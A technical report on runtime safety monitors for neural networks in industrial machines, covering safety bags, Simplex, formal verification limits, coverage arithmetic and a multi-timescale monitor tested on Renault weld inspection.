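# Online safety monitors for neural networks in industrial systems: checking the present, the near past and the near future

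## The monitor pattern and what a neural network changes

An online safety monitor runs beside a neural network in a working machine and raises an alarm when the network is not trustworthy. It reads the network's inputs and outputs, and sometimes its internal states. Engineers add one where nobody can prove in advance that the network meets its safety targets, as is usual for networks that read camera images. The idea is older than neural networks, and railway signalling, car throttles and aircraft have relied on versions of it for decades.

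Every version of the monitor pattern has the same parts. A complex function does the job well, but nobody fully trusts it. In a machine-learning system, this function is the learned component, usually a neural network ("the network" for short). A simpler checker, the monitor, runs beside it and issues a verdict of accept or alarm at every clock cycle. The decision logic takes the network's output and the verdict and issues the final output, which the machine acts on. An alarm triggers the fallback, in which the system stops, slows down, switches to a simpler function or calls a person.

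In an invented example, a network reads a camera image every 0.1 s and sets the offset of a welding torch. The permitted range is ±1.0 mm. The monitor judges each new image and offset, and its fallback is a stop, which takes 1.0 s. Harm can follow 2.0 s after the first wrong output.

### Safety bags, monitor-actuator pairs and Simplex

A checker can be much simpler than the function it checks, because "safe" is a weaker requirement than "correct". Part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional-safety standard 61508 (IEC, 2000) uses this distinction to define the safety bag, an external monitor on an independent computer, written to a different specification, that only ensures the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The approach suits railway interlocking, the logic that keeps signals and points from sending trains into each other. The main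 computer has to set routes that keep traffic moving, while the safety bag needs only the rules about what must never happen. A prototype safety module for ELEKTRA, an Austrian interlocking system, held about 100 to 200 such rules. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, describe the system in the field as two channels that use design diversity, so that a mistake in one design need not appear in the other.

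The monitor-actuator pair divides the work between two processors. *Real-Time Design Patterns*, a 2002 textbook by B. P. Douglass, describes the pattern, and *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (2014), an essay for embedded-software engineers, explains it with a car throttle. One processor, the "actuator", computes the throttle angle from the accelerator position. The other, the monitor, reads the same data and the resulting command. A heartbeat check confirms that the actuator is still processing data, and a plausibility check compares the commanded angle with the other inputs, including the brake pedal. If either check fails, the monitor resets the actuator.

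The two patterns differ on which component may return the system to a safe state. IEC allows either the safety bag or the main computer to do it. The throttle essay treats any reliance on the actuator to respond correctly as bad practice, because a faulty processor may also ignore a reset request. The stricter rule suits neural networks better, since a network's wrong outputs usually have the same form as its right ones and the network may not detect the error.

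Both patterns depend on the function and its monitor failing independently. A companion piece to *Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* shows that two protective layers that each work 99.9% of the time let through 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of faults, or one in a million, if they fail independently. A common-mode failure, in which the function and the monitor fail together from one cause, invalidates this calculation. If the torch's monitor receives its images through the same dirty lens as the network, it may work far less than 99.9% of the time on the images where the network fails.

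Unlike either of these patterns, Simplex specifies what to do when the monitor cannot determine whether a command is right. The best-known account is Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a team has formally verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and also has a much faster program that it cannot verify. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified object, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A timer limits how long the program can run, and when it finishes, a single pass through the list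 checks that the items are in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The result is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a person took the program's place.

Sorting is a generous example, because checking the answer is so much easier than finding it. A command to a physical machine may have no such test. Sha's solution is to check the state that the command would lead to. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the verified controller can still keep the machine safe, and let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows when the machine is in state $x$ and receives command $u$. The decision logic accepts $u$ only if

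$$f(x,u) \in R,$$

and otherwise hands control to the verified controller. A machine that starts inside $R$ is then still inside $R$ after every accepted command, so the fallback will work at the next cycle, and by the same reasoning at every cycle after that. Nothing in the argument depends on where $u$ came from. It does depend on a good model $f$, a trustworthy reading of $x$, and switching logic that is itself correct, which is why *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) calls for a verified supervisor as well as a verified safety controller.

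Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex, optimised normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws originally developed for the 747, with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

The early work on Simplex was also meant to let factories upgrade their software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a process improvement that worked in a pilot plant but never reached the production line. The last change to the control code had brought the whole process down, and the line manager did not want that to happen again. Redundant computers that vote on each output do not solve this problem, because upgrading a minority of them has no effect, and a bug in an upgraded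 majority makes the system fail. Simplex runs the new unit next to the old one, monitors the new unit's output without using it, and switches over once that output has settled.

The 1995 report also defines terms for discussing safety margins. Mishap states are those in which damage or injury occurs, operational states are those the application needs, and hazardous states are those in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. To show that the scheme worked, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into its control software. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the architecture to a chemical vapour deposition process used to make semiconductors.

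### What stops working

Some of the monitor pattern still applies unchanged when the controller is a neural network. According to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), Phan and colleagues built a Neural Simplex Architecture that combines a neural network as the complex controller with a verified baseline controller and a decision module. The test on $f(x,u)$ does not depend on what produced $u$, so the proof still holds when the complex controller is a network.

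However, the test needs $x$, and many of the networks that industry wants to monitor are the ones that supply $x$. When a network locates a weld seam in an image, its output is the system's only measurement of the machine's position relative to the seam. In the torch example, a one-line rule catches an offset of 1.4 mm because it is outside the permitted range. An offset of 0.6 mm is inside the range, but checking whether it is right requires the seam's position, which only the network provides.

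*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a group of certification and machine-learning specialists that included Airbus, Renault and the railway operator SNCF, reviews the standard ways of checking an output and finds problems with all of them. One is to compute the function backwards, as in squaring a square root to check it, but no calculation turns a torch offset back into the photograph it came from. Another is to test an invariant, a relation that must always hold between input and output, such as "the sorted list contains the same items as the original". For images, such relations are hard to write down. A third is to compute the answer again by another method, but engineers generally turn to machine learning for functions that no conventional method performs as well. The other method could be a second network, trained on other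 data or fed by other sensors, but showing that the two will not make the same mistakes is itself an open problem.

The underlying problem is a missing specification. Delseny and colleagues give the example of "pedestrian", which the dictionary defines as "a person going on foot", leaving out people in wheelchairs. If "person" is used instead, that word needs a definition too, and so on without end. They conclude that the training data has to count as part of the specification, and in some cases may be all of it. This largely explains how monitors are now designed. If the specification consists partly of examples, being unlike those examples is the obvious proxy for being outside the specification.

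A partial second method sometimes exists. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Simplex variant that lets the safety side use some of the network's outputs. It also describes a predecessor for self-driving cars, in which a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in laser-scanner data. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever $y \ge kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. It cannot identify the obstacle, but detecting it may be enough to avoid a collision. There seems to be little reason not to use such a method where one is available.

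When the answer can't be checked directly, a monitor can check the circumstances in which the network produced it. It can check whether the system is within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the network is designed to work. For the torch, these might include a range of light levels and a clean lens, and a monitor can test for both without knowing where the seam is. A monitor can also check whether the current input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data the network was trained on. Delseny and colleagues cite a method that measures the distance between the data seen in operation and the data seen in training, and raises an alert above a threshold. Another method they cite records which patterns of neuron activity occur during training and flags any new pattern in operation. A monitor can also follow the output over time, since a seam in a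 steel part does not change position abruptly from one image to the next.

A monitor can detect a violation only if the relevant physical and neural state reaches it through some interface, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Someone has to design that interface, and a network bought as a sealed unit may expose only its inputs and outputs.

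The larger problem is that unusual inputs and wrong answers don't always coincide. An input is out-of-model-scope (OMS) if this particular network gets it wrong, whether or not it looks familiar. If a new blue clamp appears in the torch's images, they become out-of-distribution (OOD), but the network may still find the seam correctly, in which case an alarm stops the line unnecessarily. Now suppose a faint reflection on ordinary steel, of a kind well represented in the training images, pulls the offset half a millimetre to one side. This is the dangerous case, because an OOD check would miss the error.

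The check in Sha's sorting program catches every unsorted list by construction. For a monitor that works from circumstances, an engineer can claim only that it catches some share of the network's mistakes, and somebody has to find out what share. Coverage is the share of the network's dangerous failures that the monitor detects and averts, so an alarm that comes too late to stop the torch does not count. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, including the monitor. Delseny and colleagues warned in 2021 that monitors based on OOD detection or activation patterns were still research topics, with no guarantee of reliability.

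A neural network can also remove one of the pattern's main advantages, which *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls separation. The safety case, meaning the documented argument that the system is safe enough, attaches to the checker, so engineers can retrain or replace the complex part without redoing the whole argument. The same paper claims that nobody had stated precisely when separation holds, and that a widely used certification pattern breaks it. A monitor that reads a network's internal states would seem to give up much of this separation from the start, because retraining the network makes the monitor's stored activation patterns out of date.

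### Kaakai and Raffi's three timescales

A monitor can check a neural network's inputs, internal states or outputs. The length of time it looks at is a separate choice, and Kaakai and Raffi (2023) built their design around that choice in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*. Fateh Kaakai works at the French electronics group Thales, and Paul-Marie Raffi works at IRT SystemX, a French technological research institute.

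Kaakai and Raffi observe that machine-learning models seldom do better than 99% accuracy, or one wrong answer in a hundred. At the torch's 10 images a second, that would be one error every 10 seconds on average. They do not find this rate alarming in itself, because a well-designed industrial system has no single point of failure, meaning no one component whose failure leads directly to disaster. They are concerned about persistent failure, because if a network stays wrong for a while, something else in the system has time to fail too, and the combination can be hazardous.

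The argument depends heavily on that premise, which Kaakai and Raffi base on their industrial experience and on aviation guidelines that require engineers to analyse single failures systematically. Engineers cannot assume the conclusion holds for a factory cell that has never been through such an analysis. The emphasis on persistence still looks right, and the 99% figure, if anything, understates the problem, since errors on a video stream tend to cluster, as when a dirty lens affects one image after another.

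One clock cycle in their design runs roughly as follows.

1. Sensors deliver data to the "product", their word for the component or subsystem that contains one or more AI models. The product computes its output.
2. The monitor receives the same inputs, the output, and readings of the product's internal states, taken by probes that the designers have placed in its software or hardware. It issues a verdict.
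3. The decision logic, which the paper calls the controller, combines output and verdict under rules specific to the application. The result is the "safe output".
4. A separate collector stores the operational data for later analysis.

The collector feeds an offline monitoring function, which can compute performance figures, retune the online monitor, look for drift and check the online monitor itself. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, separates real-time monitoring from scheduled evaluation of accumulated data, and would class this arrangement as a hybrid. The offline function can look for concept drift, which the review defines as a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outcomes. The online monitor can hardly do this because it generally has the inputs but not the correct outcomes, which may become known only after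 somebody has inspected the finished parts.

To explain the timescales, Kaakai and Raffi use a deliberately simple case. A physical quantity follows a straight line, $y = at + b$. A network approximates it, producing an output $\hat{y}$ at each clock time $t_k$ from start-up at $t_0$. Two bounds enclose a validity domain $V$, and the only property required of the system is

$$\hat{y}(t_k) \in V \quad \text{for all } t_k \ge t_0.$$

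An anomaly is any operating point that violates a property the system must satisfy, which here means any point outside the bounds.

Three things then go wrong. At time $t_x$ the output crosses a bound. Present-time monitoring, which judges the current cycle on its own, should catch this. Between $t_x$ and $t_y$ the output starts to oscillate, which may be an early sign that the model is failing. It takes several cycles to confirm an oscillation, so the task falls to near-past monitoring, which judges a configurable window of recent cycles. At $t_z$ the output takes on a steep trend that will carry it over the bound within the next few cycles. Near-future monitoring forecasts a configurable window of coming cycles and judges the forecast. With invented offsets for the torch, the three cases look like this:

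| Timescale | Successive offsets (mm) | Reason for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Present time | 0.1, 0.2, 1.3 | The last value is outside ±1.0 |
| Near past | 0.7, −0.7, 0.6, −0.8 | Every value is permitted, but the torch is swinging from side to side |
| Near future | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | At this rate the offset passes 1.0 in two cycles |

The middle row shows a gap in the definitions. An oscillation that stays inside the bounds violates nothing, because the one stated property concerns single points, yet Kaakai and Raffi call it an anomaly. By their own definition, it becomes one only when somebody writes a further property, such as a limit on how often the offset may change direction in a second. With the steep trend, no violation has occurred at the moment of the alarm, and the output may still level off. Each timescale therefore needs its own statement of what counts as wrong, and this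 must be written before anyone chooses an algorithm.

The straight-line example is also easier than a real application because the designer knows that the true value is $at + b$ and can make the bounds follow it. Nobody has such a formula for the torch. If the network reports a steady 0.6 mm when the correct offset is zero, the reported offset is within range, does not oscillate and has no trend, so it passes all three checks on the output. Detecting the error would take evidence from the image or from inside the network.

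Kaakai and Raffi also list five design principles, collected from industrial groups in Confiance.ai, a French research programme with more than 40 partners. A monitor should:

- detect anomalies completely while minimising false alarms;
- be no more sophisticated than the criticality of the function warrants;
- keep complexity and performance problems under control;
- share no dangerous common-mode failure with the function it monitors;
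- pose no unacceptable risk to the system's safety or security itself.

They leave the details of each to future papers. The first is a trade-off, since a more sensitive threshold tends to produce both more detections and more false alarms.

The full proposal applies the three timescales to inputs, internal states and outputs, which makes nine kinds of check. The 2023 paper has results for only one of them, present-time checks on inputs, which were tested in a weld-inspection trial at Renault. The near-past and near-future functions were still in development.

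## Deciding what the monitor has to achieve

Engineers would have little need for a monitor if they could prove that a network meets its safety target. Verification tools now come close to such a proof for some small control networks, but they are still far from one for networks that read camera images. The monitor has to cover the part of the safety target that these tools can't prove.

### What a verifier can prove

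A test shows what a network does with one input, while formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the general form of the problem:

$$\forall x \in X, \quad \psi(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ is the set of admissible inputs and $\psi$ is the property that every output must have. In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in $X$ whose output violates $\psi$. Showing that none exists proves the property.

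Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, which means that small changes to a known input $\hat{x}$ cause only small changes in the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

$$\|x-\hat{x}\| \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta.$$

For the welding torch, it could mean that changing every pixel by up to one brightness level never moves the offset by more than 0.1 mm.

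The leading tools compute guaranteed limits on the output for the whole set of inputs. If the limits are too wide to settle the question, the tools split the problem into cases and compute limits for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, which is why size matters.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The best tool settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That is impressive, but researchers chose or adapted the problems for these tools, so the result is weak evidence of how many industrial problems the tools could settle.

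The results are most relevant to small control networks. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the position and speed of the other aircraft. The software's designers could write down what it must never do, such as advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking whether the networks obeyed these rules originally took days in some cases and never finished in others, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

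*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that when a network steers a machine, engineers can also write the specification over the states of a model of that machine. One set of problems in the competition covers control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that a learned safety certificate, a network that marks which states are safe, is valid throughout a bounded region and that the machine never leaves the safe set. Simplex gets the same guarantee from its set $R$, so a proof here is useful evidence in a safety case. The networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

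Engineers can also state and check monotonicity, which means that the output moves in only one direction as a given input rises. For example, a heavier aircraft should never get a shorter estimated braking distance. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, applied such a check to a network that estimates braking distance. Their method puts lower and upper bounds on the volume of input space where monotonicity fails. These bounds are more useful than a yes-or-no answer, but they don't measure how likely a failure is, because aircraft may enter even a tiny region on every landing.

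Even a completed proof has limits. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, warns that a solver bug could invalidate its result, because the tool chain does not produce a full proof that someone could check separately. The concern is realistic, since eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The case study aimed only to show that training could produce a network that meets the specification, so it did not evaluate how well the network performs.

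The results are much weaker for images. One 2026 benchmark uses classifiers trained to make their robustness provable. The one with the best certified score is right on 83.54% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. For 66.04% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the answer stays right when every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 255. The verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds on another 6.58%. This network is about as good as current methods can make a provably robust classifier for that task, but it gets about one ordinary image in six wrong, and most factories would reject it for that error rate alone.

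The competition includes larger networks, including one with 138 million parameters, but researchers usually have to shrink something. The image transformers have two or three layers. The object detector has a much smaller core than the original and reads images of 52 × 52 pixels. In industry, even images of 224 × 224 pixels can count as small, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier used on industrial cases in the Confiance.ai programme. A benchmark on camera movement considers shifts of around 0.01 mm, but the camera on a welding robot presumably moves further than that whenever the robot starts.

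Better algorithms and more computing power may help verification scale, but neither will supply a missing specification. *Quality Assurance of Weld Seams Using Laser Triangulation Imaging* (2022) uses the consensus vote of a committee of experts as the correct answer to whether a weld is sound. *Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (2021) describes weld inspection at the car-parts maker Faurecia, where the client asked for at least 97% accuracy. A team can measure accuracy on a sample of welds, but a verifier cannot use a committee's votes or a percentage as the property $\psi$.

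Defining the set $X$ is also a problem. It should cover the images that the network will receive in service, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a precise mathematical definition of those images rarely exists. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image. Even if the network were proved robust in every region, the proof would not cover images outside them. A network that outputs 0.0 mm for every image is perfectly robust, so the proof would not establish accuracy either.

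A safety analysis usually asks for something else, the probability of failure on demand. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, connect this measure, which comes from IEC 61508, to a network's error rate. If $p(x)$ is the probability of meeting input $x$ in operation and $f^*(x)$ is the correct answer, then

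$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne f^*(x)],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. To turn robustness proofs into this number, someone would have to know how much of $p(x)$ falls inside the proved regions. For camera images the answer is probably close to nothing. Bensalem and colleagues argue for statistical guarantees instead, partly because failures of machine-learning models are "too easy to find" for anyone to assume a perfect one.

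Surrogates, networks that replace a slower physics model, are an exception because engineers can write requirements against the physics model's correct answers. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) gives an example in which the output has to stay between a lower and an upper bound when the inputs vary by 5%. Teams with a network like this should prove the requirements they can and design the monitor to cover the rest.

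### From an accident target to a coverage figure

The safety analysis sets a tolerable accident rate, and the monitor's target follows from it. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous network failures and $c$ the monitor's coverage. An accident happens when the network fails dangerously and the monitor does not avert the result, so

$$\text{accident rate} = \lambda\,(1-c).$$

Suppose the torch's network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the target is one accident in a million hours. Then $1-c$ can be at most $10^{-3}$, so the monitor needs at least 99.9% coverage.

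Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, explain why this formula is so attractive: estimating the two factors separately should take far less testing than estimating the accident rate directly. Some arithmetic shows how much less. If the monitor's true coverage were only 99.9%, it would pass $n$ independent dangerous cases without a miss with probability $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9%, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

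$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 cases are enough if the monitor misses none of them, and about 4,700 if it misses one. Testing the accident rate directly is far slower. At exactly $10^{-6}$ accidents per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-10^{-6}T}$, which falls to 0.05 only after about 3 million hours. One welding cell running day and night would need more than 340 years.

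The team saves test time only if it produces dangerous cases on purpose, by simulation, by staging them or by altering recorded images. A network that fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours takes 3 million hours to produce 3,000 dangerous failures, so waiting for them to happen saves nothing. Results from deliberately produced cases hold only as far as those cases resemble the failures that occur in service. The cases also have to be independent, so 3,000 consecutive images through one dirty lens count as a single case.

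The other factor also needs evidence. If a team has 95% confidence in its upper limit for $\lambda$ and 95% in its lower limit for $c$, the guaranteed confidence in the product is only 90%, because either claim could be wrong. Terrosi and colleagues go further and call the shortcut "illusory", because coverage depends on which failures the network produces and may change whenever someone retrains it. The formula is still the right way to set a target, but it is much weaker as evidence that a particular network and monitor have met it.

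### One wrong output or many

The figure of $10^{-3}$ per hour in the example above was assumed. Engineers are more likely to have an error rate per image, such as the 1% that Kaakai and Raffi take as typical. At 10 images a second, that is 360 wrong images an hour. If every one were treated as a dangerous failure, the monitor would need a coverage that nobody could demonstrate, so the team has to decide which errors count as dangerous.

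Kaakai and Raffi tolerate single errors but worry about persistent ones, because another component is more likely to fail during a longer error. Suppose a limit switch would stop a straying torch, and the switch fails once every 10,000 hours on average. The chance that the switch fails during a single wrong image, which lasts 0.1 s, is about 3 in a billion. During an error that lasts a minute, the chance is 600 times as high.

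This reasoning works only if somebody notices a broken switch immediately. If the switch can fail silently and a technician tests it every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 5% of the time. Any error, short or long, then has about a 5% chance of occurring while the switch is broken. Whether a single wrong output is tolerable therefore depends on how quickly people find faults in the rest of the system.

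It also depends on whether the next output can correct the last. In the torch example, harm can follow 2.0 s after the first wrong output. If the torch recovers when a correct offset arrives before then, a single wrong output is harmless, but a run of about 20 is dangerous. Kaakai and Raffi tested their monitor at Renault, where the network gives a preliminary verdict on finished welds and a human operator checks the result. If the network passes a bad weld, its output for the next part can't correct the mistake. The operator may still catch it, but Kaakai and Raffi expect the operator's attention to drop because almost all the welds are good. Their argument fits a network that steers a machine better than it fits their own test case.

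For a steering network, what matters is how errors follow one another. If 1% of outputs are wrong and errors are independent, the probability that three given consecutive outputs are all wrong is $0.01^3 = 10^{-6}$. If each error is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is $0.01 \times 0.9^2 = 0.0081$, which is 8,100 times as high. The accuracy is the same in both cases. At the torch's 36,000 images an hour, the difference looks like this:

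| | Independent errors | Each error followed by another with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that three given consecutive images are all wrong | 0.000001 | 0.0081 |
| Runs of at least 3 wrong images, per hour | 0.04 | 29 |
| Runs of at least 20 wrong images (2.0 s), per hour | Practically none | 4.9 |

The value 0.9 is invented, but dependence between errors is real. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) studies an emergency-braking system that brakes only when its network detects an obstacle. Its model makes the chance of detection depend on the distance to the obstacle and on recent detections, rather than treating each image as independent. A real network may be worse than either column, because the probability of another error can rise during a run of errors. If a dirty lens has caused errors on 50 images in a row, the network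 will almost certainly get the next one wrong too.

In the last row of the table, there are 4.9 dangerous failures an hour instead of one in 1,000 hours, so an accident target of $10^{-6}$ per hour would allow the monitor to miss only one failure in about 5 million. Demonstrating that would take nearly 15 million independent cases. In practice, the team would have to improve the network or rely on other barriers with known failure rates. The team should therefore measure the lengths of error runs on recorded sequences before it sets a coverage target. It can't get these lengths from accuracy on a shuffled test set, which is the figure most often available.

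### Five requirements that compete

Coverage is only part of the target. The five design principles from Confiance.ai also address cost, independence and the harm that a monitor can do, but they are too general to test as they stand. For the torch, they might become the following requirements, with invented figures:

| Principle | Requirement for the torch |
|---|---|
| Complete detection with few false alarms | Avert 99.9% of dangerous failures, which means an alarm within 1.0 s of the first wrong output. Cause at most one unnecessary stop per 8-hour shift |
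| Effort in proportion to criticality | Derive the 99.9% from the accident target, and leave out checks that it does not call for |
| Manageable complexity and performance | Deliver a verdict every 0.1 s on the cell's existing computer |
| No common-mode failure | Include at least one check that does not depend on the network's camera |
| No harm from the monitor | Keep accidents caused by unnecessary stops well below the accident target, and stop the torch if the monitor crashes |

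The first principle weighs detection against false alarms, and the limit on false alarms is stricter than it looks. A shift contains 288,000 images, so a limit of one unnecessary stop per shift allows a false alarm on at most one image in 288,000. Kaakai and Raffi's checks for blurred, dark or overexposed images fell far short of this. In an independent evaluation, the checks caught 90% to 100% of the degraded images, but 21% to 32% of their alarms were false.

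False alarms also bring detection into conflict with the rule that the monitor should do no harm. Terrosi and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind. The simple formula ignores such accidents, so it needs another term. If $r$ is the rate of false alarms and $h$ is the probability that one of them causes an accident,

$$\text{accident rate} = \lambda\,(1-c) + r\,h.$$

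If one unnecessary stop in 100,000 injures somebody, one false alarm per shift causes $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ accidents an hour. This exceeds the whole target of $10^{-6}$, even if the monitor never misses a real failure. A more sensitive threshold could therefore make this cell more dangerous by raising more false alarms.

Adding checks can also stop the line more often. Nine checks that each raise one false alarm per shift could stop it up to nine times a shift. Extra checks also make the monitor harder to verify, and much of the case for a monitor depends on its being simpler than the network. The principle of proportionate effort gives a reason to stop adding checks once the monitor reaches the required coverage.

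Making a monitor more independent of the network can make it worse at detecting the network's errors. The evidence that a network is misreading a particular image may exist only in its internal states. A monitor that reads those states depends on the same camera and computation as the network, and often the same training data, so a single cause may make both fail. A separate sensor avoids much of this dependence but adds cost and complexity. Common-mode failures also make the coverage figure unreliable, so the team should not treat independence as just another quantity to trade.

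*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) says that monitors face an open challenge in providing enough protection while leaving the model enough freedom to be worth using. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) shows this trade-off by separately measuring the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. With a single combined score, a monitor could rate well even if it kept the machine stopped.

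Some of these conflicts come from the fallback, not the monitor. If the torch can lift clear and slow down instead of stopping dead, a false alarm delays work by a few seconds and $h$ may fall by a large factor. The team can then use a more sensitive threshold with the same monitor. It therefore makes sense to choose the fallback before setting the limit on false alarms, though teams often do the reverse when they add a monitor to a machine that already has an emergency stop.

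## Checking the present: inputs, internal states and outputs

A present-time check can use one camera image, the network's internal values as it processes that image, the resulting offset, and any other sensor readings from the same clock cycle of the torch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts monitors by which of these they observe. ODD monitors test the operating conditions, often with extra sensors. OOD monitors compare the input with the training data and ignore the network. OMS monitors look for signs of error in the network's internal values or output.

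Other researchers use the terms OOD and OMS differently. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses them for two ways of scoring a monitor, and any monitor can be scored both ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out-of-model-scope when it fails to activate the internal features that the network's answer relies on. This report still uses OMS for inputs that the network gets wrong.

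### Rules for measured conditions

An ODD check is the simplest to build, because it only has to compare measured conditions with the permitted ones. Torens, Jünger and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested such a check in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), using a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A network searched the drone's camera images for people on the landing site. The monitor checked that the drone was 20 to 50 m above the ground, inside a permitted area and flying at no more than 10 m/s, with its camera within 10° of vertical. The team based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement.

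The tests used mannequins in place of people. Over 12 flights, some deliberately outside the limits, the camera took 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587. On this sample, the network's precision (the share of its detections that were real) was 0.74, and its recall (the share of mannequins it found) was 0.51. On the images inside the limits, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

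That is a large gain for a few comparisons, but its size depends on the flight plan, which gave the monitor many inputs to reject by including flights at 10 m and 80 m and others with the camera tilted by 45°. Inside the limits, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins, and the ODD rules could not detect those errors.

Each rule also needs a trustworthy measurement. Even height above ground had to be calculated. Satellite positioning gives altitude relative to a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor had to subtract the terrain height using a stored map. In the torch's cell, a light meter could check the light level, but the obvious way to detect a dirty lens is to check the image itself.

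### The Renault weld-inspection trial

Kaakai and Raffi applied rules to the image itself in their trial at Renault, which involved welds on car rear axles. Several cameras photograph each weld, and the operator classifies it as compliant, non-compliant or unknown. An unknown classification leads to a deeper investigation. A study with Renault's representatives identified brightness and blur as the two conditions that most affected the network's preliminary verdicts.

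The team measured how dark or blurred an image could be before the network started to fail, because nobody could calculate it. They ran the network on altered images and recorded its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score dropped sharply outside a certain range of brightness, so they used that range as the permitted one. They set the blur limit in the same way. In operation, the monitor measures the brightness and blur of each image and raises an alarm if either is outside its limits. It needs no access to the network's internal states.

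Kaakai and Raffi call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but it is closer to an operational design domain (ODD) rule, because the limits come from tests of the network rather than from the spread of the training data. Setting the limits this way is the best feature of the design because it ties the alarm to a measured loss of performance.

The French testing laboratory LNE, which was independent of the developers, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 randomly selected images. LNE graded the degradation of each image. An alarm on a moderately or heavily degraded image counted as correct, and an alarm on a clean or slightly degraded one counted as false. Precision here is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of degraded images that raised an alarm:

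| Degradation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Too light | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The recall is good, especially for brightness. The precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how many of the test images were degraded. If half of them were too dark, a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.99 would mean a false alarm on 26% of the good images. With the same false alarm rate, in a plant where only one image in 100 is too dark, about one alarm in 27 would be genuine. Some of LNE's false alarms may have come from slightly degraded images near the dividing line, which would make them less worrying. Kaakai and Raffi say that a later version needs to produce fewer false alarms.

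A bigger problem is that LNE scored the monitor on finding degraded images, not on catching wrong weld classifications. Kaakai and Raffi say recall matters because passing a bad weld is dangerous, but their recall figures do not measure how often the monitor catches that error. A cracked weld that the network passes in a sharp, well-lit photograph does not affect the figures, and an alarm on a blurred photograph counts as a success even if the network classified the weld correctly.

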